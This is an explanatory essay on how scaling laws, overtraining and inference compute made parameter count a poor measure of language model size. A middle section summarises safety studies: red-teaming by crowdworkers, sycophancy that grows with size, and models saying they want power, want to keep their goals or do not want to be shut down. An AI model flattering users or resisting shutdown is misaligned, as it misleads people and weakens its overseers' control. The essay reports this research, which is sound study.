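# Why parameter count stopped being a meaningful measure of language model size

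## 2018–2022: Parameter count stands for size, and safety results are plotted against it

The parameter count of a language model is the number of adjustable values, or weights, that training sets. From 2018 to about 2022 it was the usual measure of a model's size. Developers put it in model names, and researchers plotted results against it. It was a fair guide to a model's training cost and test performance, and many people assumed that it was also some guide to how the model would behave.

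Parameter count became a much poorer guide after 2022, as developers began to train small models on far more text, build models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one piece of text, and train small models on the output of larger ones. Two models with the same count can now differ widely in cost, ability and behaviour. This matters particularly to safety researchers because much of their early work measured a harmful behaviour in models of several sizes and plotted the results against parameter count. Such plots are easy to extend, by eye or by formula, to models that nobody has built yet.

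### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about 1.4 tokens per word in the web pages they used. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows at each position in existing text. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have made that token more probable, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction.

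Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10%, the loss on that token is 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms); at 20%, it is 1.6. The loss cannot reach zero, because even a perfect predictor could not be certain how a sentence will continue.

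This stage, pretraining, produces a model that continues text. Post-training is all the training after that. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

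The models that set the pattern in these years were dense, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. That makes the cost of training easy to estimate. To process one token, a dense model with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find the corrections costs about twice as much, or 4N. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put the cost at 6N operations per token, which over D training tokens comes to

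C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passage a model reads at once. For the models that Kaplan and colleagues mainly studied, which read 1,024 tokens at once, this is a small part of the total, but with very long passages it can become a large one.

### Why one number was enough

The right-hand side of the formula contains both N and D, so N determines C only where D is constant or varies with N. This was true of OpenAI's GPT series, which most people had in mind when they talked about large language models.

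GPT-1, released in 2018 with 117 million parameters, is a transformer, a kind of neural network built as a stack of similar layers. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which kept most of that design. The researchers moved a normalisation step inside each layer, enlarged the vocabulary to 50,257 tokens and doubled the length of text the model could read at once, from 512 to 1,024 tokens. They trained four models on the same 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The smallest was the same size as GPT-1, and they named the largest GPT-2. None of the four was trained for the tests in the table.

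| Parameters | LAMBADA: last word of a passage, % correct | Children's Book Test: missing noun, % correct | WikiText-103: perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 45.99 | 87.65 | 37.50 |
| 345 million | 55.48 | 92.35 | 26.37 |
| 762 million | 60.12 | 93.45 | 22.05 |
| 1,542 million | 63.24 | 93.30 | 17.48 |

Perplexity, an exponentiated form of the loss, falls with each increase in model size. The error on LAMBADA also falls, though by less each time, and the two largest models are level on the noun test. Radford and colleagues described the overall pattern as log-linear, meaning that multiplying the size by a given factor adds a roughly constant amount to the score.

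*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's training process as similar to GPT-2's, with a bigger model, more text of more kinds and a longer run. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Because D was the same for all eight, compute was proportional to parameters. The smallest model took about 6 × 125 million × 300 billion = 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP and the largest 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1,400 times the compute for 1,400 times the parameters. Within this family, plotting results against N therefore gives the same graph as plotting them against C, apart from the axis labels.

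Ability also rose with parameter count. Brown and colleagues averaged the models' accuracy over 42 benchmarks and found that it rose steadily with size when the prompt contained only an instruction, and more steeply when the prompt also contained worked examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest model answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several.

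Parameter counts and training text grew together from one generation of models to the next. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times the parameters of GPT-2, and *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that it was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2. For most purposes, nobody needed to ask which increase had made the model more capable. The paper also records a discussion in which one participant said that the growth of ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several others expected it to continue well beyond GPT-3.

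A single number would still have been a poor description if models with the same count but different shapes had performed differently. Kaplan and colleagues checked this. Nearly all of a standard transformer's parameters follow from its number of layers and its width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token inside the model:

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters. A few wide layers can have as many parameters as many narrow ones. When Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. One model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers, the number in GPT-2.

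"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" leaves embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, out of its parameter count, N. Models of very different depths then fell on one curve, whereas including the embeddings blurred the trend and made depth appear to matter a good deal.

### The power law for loss

The curve in question comes from models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on as many as 23 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it with a power law:

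L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

L is the loss in nats. The constant N_c depends on how one splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The finding is the exponent, which determines how fast the loss falls as N grows. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5% whatever the starting size. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million parameters, 2.68 for 200 million and 2.38 for a billion. Ten times the parameters cut the loss by about 16%, and halving it would take some 9,000 times as many. Going from 100 million to a billion parameters raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct token from about 6% to about 9%.

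These returns were modest but dependable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the upper end of their range. Brown and colleagues cited this smoothness as a reason to build GPT-3, noting that loss correlates well with scores on many tasks. Kaplan and colleagues were more careful, leaving open whether a better loss would improve performance on the tasks people care about and warning that a smooth curve could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

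The law in N alone applies to models that have trained nearly to their limit on plentiful text. Where text may run short, they gave a formula with both quantities:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(0.076/0.095) + D_c/D]^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens

(A joint fit gave slightly different constants.) If the parameter count N grows while the amount of training text D stays fixed, the second term eventually dominates and more parameters help very little. By their estimate, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid the penalty.

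Kaplan and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens, called the compute-optimal split, and this had more influence on what developers built. They found that the best parameter count, N, grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger but train it on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Until a revised rule replaced it in 2022, this advice gave developers a quantitative reason to use most of their extra compute on parameters.

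They also worked out where their own equations had to fail. Extended far enough, the trend for compute predicts a lower loss than the trend for data allows. The two lines cross at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They had no theory to explain the curves, and said this made it difficult to know when to trust them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, still describes a scaling law as a local description of data rather than a universal theorem, because slopes differ between experimental regimes.

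In ordinary use, people cited the parameter count without such reservations. The AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge wrote in 2023 that model size had been the "gold standard" for judging roughly how good a system would be.

### Safety research takes over the axis

Parameter count was a convenient axis for studying harmful behaviour, because a developer with models in several sizes could run a new test on all of them and plot the results as a curve. Sometimes larger models did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. This drew attention because almost everything else about language models seemed to improve with size.

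In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) had reason to expect inverse scaling, where larger models do worse. A model that learns to predict human writing learns common errors along with common truths, and a better predictor should reproduce the errors more faithfully. They called the resulting answers imitative falsehoods and wrote 817 questions to elicit them, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 with 350 million parameters answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The version with 175 billion parameters answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

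To find hard questions, the researchers tried their drafts on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and dropped those it answered correctly every time, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without trying them out. The models answered in full sentences, and the researchers marked each answer by hand for whether it was truthful and, separately, whether it was informative. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. A human participant with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time. The results for GPT-3 with its standard prompt were as follows.

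| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

GPT-Neo/J, an openly available family trained on different text, fell from 43.6% truthful at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion, and GPT-2 fell from 35.4% to 29.3%. UnifiedQA, a family trained further on question answering, showed a smaller and less regular decline, from 58.0% at 60 million to 54.0% at 2.8 billion.

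The share of answers that were both truthful and informative, shown in the last column of the table, hardly changed after the first step, so small models may have scored well mainly by saying little. Lin and colleagues also had a multiple-choice version of the test, in which a model cannot stay vague. The larger models did worse on that version too, although no model did much better than guessing.

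The selection of questions raises another doubt, because it put the largest GPT-3 at a particular disadvantage. On the 380 questions that nobody had tested beforehand, the average truth score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.378 at 350 million parameters to 0.258 at 6.7 billion, then rose slightly to 0.284 at 175 billion. Selection may therefore explain the last step of the decline, but it does not explain the rest, or the decline in GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Every model family improved with size on those control questions, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the decline, not the wording.

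Size affected truthfulness less than the prompt did. In the 175-billion-parameter model, a prompt that encouraged honesty raised the truthful share to 58.1%, and one that encouraged falsehood lowered it to 12.5%. That is a range of 46 points, compared with 17 between the smallest and largest models. An appendix added other groups' results with newer models. These included InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had post-trained on human preferences; Gopher, which had more carefully filtered training text; and an Anthropic model trained to respond as if it had been given a prompt asking for honest and harmless answers. At these models' largest sizes, scores on the multiple-choice version rose again with parameter count. Without the training on the prompt, the Anthropic model's scores fell with size, as the earlier models' had.

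The same appendix estimates that, if the InstructGPT trend continued in a straight line, a model would need 10^20 parameters to score even 48%, against 95% for a human. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice and noted that they had only three data points per model. They concluded that changing how models are trained was more promising than making them larger.

**Red-teaming at three sizes.** A year later the method of training became part of the experimental design. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, who worked at Anthropic, hired 324 crowdworkers to hold conversations with an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. Behind the assistant stood one of twelve models, and the workers did not know which. There were three sizes, 2.7, 13 and 52 billion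 parameters, and each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it the format;
- the same model with a prompt of fourteen conversations in which the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless;
- rejection sampling, in which the prompted model writes sixteen replies and a preference model picks out the two least harmful;
- a model with RLHF, trained to raise the score that the preference model gives.

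The workers made 38,961 attacks. After each one, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored the assistant's replies for harmlessness. Ganguli and colleagues judged each conversation by its worst reply. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling was the most resistant at small sizes, and RLHF matched it at 52 billion parameters, though the rejection-sampling models often resisted attacks by being evasive.

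The evidence for that one sloping line has some weaknesses. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The slope appears only in the harmlessness score, and RLHF had trained those models to score highly on it. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, their agreement with one another was poor to fair. However, the result held up under a statistical check for the skill of individual attackers, which varied a great deal.

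Ganguli and colleagues were surprised by the flat lines because earlier work had usually found that larger models produce more toxic text. When discussing a similar discrepancy, the failure of the fourteen-conversation prompt to help, they suggested that fixed test prompts might be less demanding than a live opponent.

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) produced the broadest survey of this kind, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which first circulated in 2022. Writing test questions by hand is slow, so they had language models do it. For most of the tests, they asked a model for statements that a person with a certain trait would agree or disagree with, and kept the statements whose labels a preference model was most confident about. They used this and related methods to create 154 sets of questions, on subjects from personality and politics to the wish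 to avoid being shut down. Crowdworkers who checked the main group of question sets agreed with about 95% of the labels.

They ran the tests on seven sizes of Anthropic model: 810 million parameters, then 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22 and 52 billion. They also varied RLHF from 0 to 1,000 training steps. Their most cited result concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. Each question began with an invented biography of the user. For example, a user might introduce himself as a doctoral student who thinks private firms have too much influence on language research, then ask whether the model agrees. The questions came from surveys on politics, philosophy and language research, and had no correct answer because informed people disagree about them.

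Larger models matched the user's view more often. On the philosophy and language-research questions, more than 90% of answers from the 52-billion-parameter models matched it. The trend was similar regardless of the amount of RLHF, even with none. Perez and colleagues thought the sycophancy might come from the pretraining text, which includes conversations between like-minded people on sites such as Reddit. They also found that the preference models scored sycophantic answers higher, so RLHF did not discourage them.

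Results on other tests were more varied. Larger models more often gave answers expressing a wish to gain resources or power, or to preserve their goals. More RLHF made models more likely to take sides on gun rights and immigration, and to say they did not want to be shut down. Gender bias in pronoun choice showed no consistent trend with size. Perez and colleagues stressed that they had measured only the models' written answers, which do not necessarily show that the models want anything.

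Tests on another developer's models soon supported the sycophancy result. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used the same three sets of questions to test Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% between 8 and 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% between 62 and 540 billion. Here, however, post-training did matter, as instruction tuning made the PaLM models more sycophantic at every size.

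### What extending the line assumes

Suppose that a behaviour becomes more frequent in models of 1, 10 and 50 billion parameters, and that someone extends the line to 500 billion. The forecast depends on three assumptions:

- the training recipe stays fixed, where the recipe means the data, the architecture, the post-training and everything else apart from size;
- a higher N makes the model more capable;
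- greater capability is what changes the behaviour.

A model's capability depends on its parameter count, training data and training recipe, and its behaviour depends on its capability and the recipe. Plotting behaviour against parameter count alone therefore gives a usable line only if the data and recipe stay fixed or change in step with parameter count.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that studies of how loss scales typically keep the recipe fixed by holding the architecture and training data constant. Safety researchers did the same within a model family, which was sound for comparing models in that family. It was less sound for forecasting, because the next large model will probably have a new recipe. Ganguli and colleagues had already shown that the recipe can change the trend. They tested four versions that started from the same three pretrained models, and the harmlessness score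 changed with parameter count for one version but stayed flat for the others. Nobody could have predicted the resistance of a 500-billion-parameter model from that graph without knowing how its developer would train it.

Results on sycophancy show the same problem across developers. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from running the language-research questions from Perez and colleagues on OpenAI's pretrained models. These models agreed with the user only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and the rate did not rise with size. Davinci scored 53.7% and its successor, davinci-002, scored 53.5%. An OpenAI employee added that the pretrained GPT-4 scored 56.7%. Two models with post-training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

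Perez suggested in the comments that the difference might come from how the post's author had computed the rate, and another reader pointed to the wording of the prompt. The author tried both changes, and the results barely changed. The cause of the disagreement remained unclear, but the trend in Anthropic's models evidently did not carry over to OpenAI's. Part of the explanation may be that "sycophancy" covers more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) later found that every pretrained model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, but that models gave in to a user's objections mostly after post-training.

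How far capability drives a behaviour varies from case to case. The argument for it is strongest for TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues predicted the direction of the trend from the way models learn, and the same models improved on control questions about ordinary facts as they did worse on questions about popular errors. Sycophancy had a plausible explanation based on conversations on the internet, but no comparable test. The flat lines in the red-teaming study had no explanation. No single trend should be expected for safety as a whole, and later work supports this. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) sorted published trends by type of risk and found that some worsen with scale, some improve, and many are flat or mixed.

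The assumption that more parameters mean more capability seemed the safest of the three, but the reported count sometimes left out part of the system. Ganguli and colleagues say in a footnote that their rejection-sampling models have 2N parameters, because a preference model of equal size runs alongside the language model, yet their graph plots them at N. The training text was a larger problem. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so a larger model always used more compute. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, a developer can use the same compute to train a model with a tenth of the parameters on ten times the text. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents implied that developers should not go far in that direction, and while developers followed them, small models were nearly always weak.

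## 2022–2024: Small models trained on far more text

The advice to spend most extra compute on parameters lasted about two years. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published an analysis of larger models and concluded that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. Developers soon trained small models on many times more text than this rule called for, because small models cost less to run. By 2024, two models with about the same parameter count could differ more than tenfold in training compute.

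### Chinchilla and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked which combination of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute (C). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways:

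- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then found the size with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. At every budget, the loss plotted against parameter count forms a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small, and models to the right have had too little text.
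- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs.

By these estimates, the best parameter count grows with training compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 0.73. With an exponent near 0.5, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

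The formula has one term for each source of loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the terms come to 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. The shortage of text adds almost five times as much loss as the shortage of parameters. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would have had a loss only about 0.05 lower than Gopher's.

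To find the best split, one replaces D with C/(6N) and looks for the value of N at which the loss stops falling. This gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more text. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and because α and β are similar, the exponent is close to one half. N and D then grow at nearly the same rate, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant. Hoffmann and colleagues found a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, one with 67 billion on 1.5 trillion, and one the size of GPT-3 on 3.7 trillion, twelve times as many as OpenAI used.

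Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and training works best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for all their models, so a loss measured early in a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Many of their models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

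Their decision to leave out the embeddings mattered too, because embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) cite a reanalysis in which including the embeddings raised the fitted exponent for parameters from 0.135 to 0.366.

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher. The formula predicts a loss of 1.937 for Chinchilla and 1.993 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

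| Test | Gopher (280 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench: average over 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| TruthfulQA, with no worked examples | 29.5% | 43.6% |

On LAMBADA, Chinchilla also narrowly beat a model with 530 billion parameters, which scored 76.6%. The comparison with Gopher is not perfectly controlled, because DeepMind had also changed the algorithm that updates the parameters. Chinchilla's training text, four times as long as Gopher's, was also more likely to include some test material. Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters and the same training compute, which a ranking by parameter count would not have predicted.

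Lin and colleagues had reported that larger models tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, and attributed this to their better prediction of human writing. Chinchilla predicts text better than Gopher yet scored 14 points higher, which contradicts that explanation. The two models still appear to support the trend when compared by parameter count, since Chinchilla is smaller. Toxicity barely differed, with an automatic classifier giving unprompted text from Gopher a mean score of 0.081 and text from Chinchilla 0.087.

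### Later checks of the formula

The published formula does not quite agree with the rule of 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that its coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter. Working at the research group Epoch AI, they reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. They then fitted the formula again:

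L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This version gives a best ratio of about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed.

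Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the stated parameter counts of all 50 models in DeepMind's table differ from the counts that a standard formula gives for the stated layer sizes, by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter with all three.

The form of the Chinchilla formula is less well established than the ratio. It treats parameters and text as independent sources of loss. *Skaling* (2026) presents a formula in which they interact. On one large collection of training runs, its errors were less than half those of the Chinchilla formula when extrapolated to more text.

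### Why developers trained past the rule

The rule of 20 minimises the cost of training alone. After release, a model also has to process every token that users send and receive, at a cost of about 2N operations each. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the two costs together:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

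Researchers then looked for the way to reach a given loss with the least total compute, counting both training and use. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach that loss, but it uses less compute for each token it processes after training. The best model size therefore falls as expected use rises.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. That use would take 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained for longer to reach the same loss, would process the same tokens with 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The extra training would take about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would save 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP overall, or 17% of the lifetime total.

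The savings in money can be larger than the savings in computation, because chips work inefficiently when they generate an answer one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. Under these assumptions, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters that processes 2 trillion tokens costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality, although it uses only 1.3% more operations than the minimum. However, the developer has to guess the demand before training starts to make this calculation.

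Training a model on more tokens than the compute-optimal number is called overtraining, a slightly misleading term because the model's loss continues to fall. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found no point at which the models stopped improving. But only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the gains at high ratios were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict.

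Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found that the loss of overtrained models is also predictable. They trained 104 models on up to 640 tokens per parameter. Using only small runs, they forecast the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the runs behind the forecast. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N, on the assumption that α and β are equal:

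L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

where η is half of α and the constants a and b come from A and B. For each value of M, the loss above E falls at the same rate as compute grows, and changing M only shifts the line up or down.

The formula also shows why moderate overtraining raises the loss so little. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies that η is about 0.18, so going from 20 tokens per parameter to 40 at the same compute increases the part of the loss above E by less than 1%, and going to 200 increases it by about 9%. But the model with 200 tokens per parameter is about a third of the size of the one with 20, and takes about a third as much compute to run.

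Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download, went much further than this.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 |
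| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 | 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |

The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. An appendix to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama 2 7B as trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio, Gemma 7B at 857 times and Gemma 2 9B at 889 times. Those figures appear to be tokens per parameter, and dividing them by the recommended 20 gives the much smaller multiples in the table.

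LLaMA 7B took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Llama 3 8B has a similar number of parameters but took about 7.2 × 10^23, or 17 times as much.

### Comparing 8 billion parameters with 77 billion and 175 billion

Training Llama 3 8B took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, according to the formula C ≈ 6ND. Under the rule of 20, D = 20N, so C ≈ 120N². The compute-optimal model for the same budget would therefore have √(7.2 × 10^23 / 120), or about 77 billion, parameters and train on about 1.55 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts the following losses for these two models and for GPT-3.

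| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Original coefficients, as printed | Original coefficients, unrounded | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.949 | 1.944 | 2.022 |
| 77 billion parameters, 1.55 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.929 | 1.914 | 1.968 |
| GPT-3: 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 3.15 × 10^23 | 2.002 | 1.976 | 2.009 |

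Only losses in the same column are comparable, because each fit has its own value of E. In every column, the 77-billion-parameter model has a slightly lower loss than the 8-billion-parameter model. The gap ranges from 0.02 to 0.05, so the larger model typically gives the correct token a probability 2% to 6% higher. In use, the smaller model does about a tenth as much computation per token.

With the original coefficients, the 8-billion-parameter model's predicted loss is 0.03 to 0.05 lower than GPT-3's, but with the refit it is 0.013 higher, because very large amounts of text add less benefit under the refit. A model with 8 billion parameters would then need about 70 trillion tokens to match GPT-3.

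These figures are all predictions from a formula that describes DeepMind's text and training methods, whereas Meta and OpenAI used their own. Llama 3 8B is also far outside the range of the original experiments, which rarely went above 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues found that gains slow at high ratios, which suggests that the predictions for this model are somewhat too low.

Even so, these predictions differ greatly from those based on parameter count alone. Kaplan and colleagues' power law in N predicts a loss of 2.03 for 8 billion parameters and 1.60 for 175 billion, a gap of more than 0.4. With the amount of text taken into account, the gap shrinks to about 0.05 at most, and it is uncertain which model has the lower loss.

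### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

Two models with the same loss may still respond differently to post-training. To study this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, starting from copies its developers had saved at many points during pretraining and released. They used Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two answers.

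Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed only as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters, which damaged a model's predictions more the longer it had trained. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Longer pretraining gives a better model that is also more fragile, and beyond some point the added fragility outweighs the improvement. Smaller changes to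 the parameters do less damage, but they also limit how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

The amount of pretraining may also affect safety training, most of which developers do afterward. If two models are the same size, the same safety training may work less well on the one with more pretraining, or do more damage to its other abilities. A safety result for "a 7-billion-parameter model" would then be incomplete without the number of training tokens.

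The evidence for this is still indirect. Springer and colleagues measured instruction following and general ability, but not whether the models refused harmful requests. They left reinforcement learning, a major part of safety training, to later work. They also saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, with 1,875, lies between the two.

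### Compute spent at use can replace parameters

The lifetime-cost calculation assumes that a model answers each question once. A user can also have a small model attempt the same question many times and keep the best answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. Making k attempts with an N-parameter model takes about 2Nk operations per token, so a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one.

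Roberts and colleagues added a term, G/k^γ, to the Chinchilla formula, where k is the number of attempts and G and γ are fitted constants. They then searched for the best model under two fixed budgets, one for training and one for use. The best models were much smaller than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends, and were trained on far more text. A second method, which modelled accuracy directly, favoured even more overtraining.

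They also tested the prediction on real models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. They added 21 overtrained models of their own to 85 existing ones, then compared models trained with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP each, giving every model the same amount of inference compute. The best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for one with 455 million. The smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts with its inference compute, while the larger model could make two.

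Overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best overtrained model reached 66.8% after one type of fine-tuning, and the best compute-optimal model reached 57.6%. The best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat, which agrees with the finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

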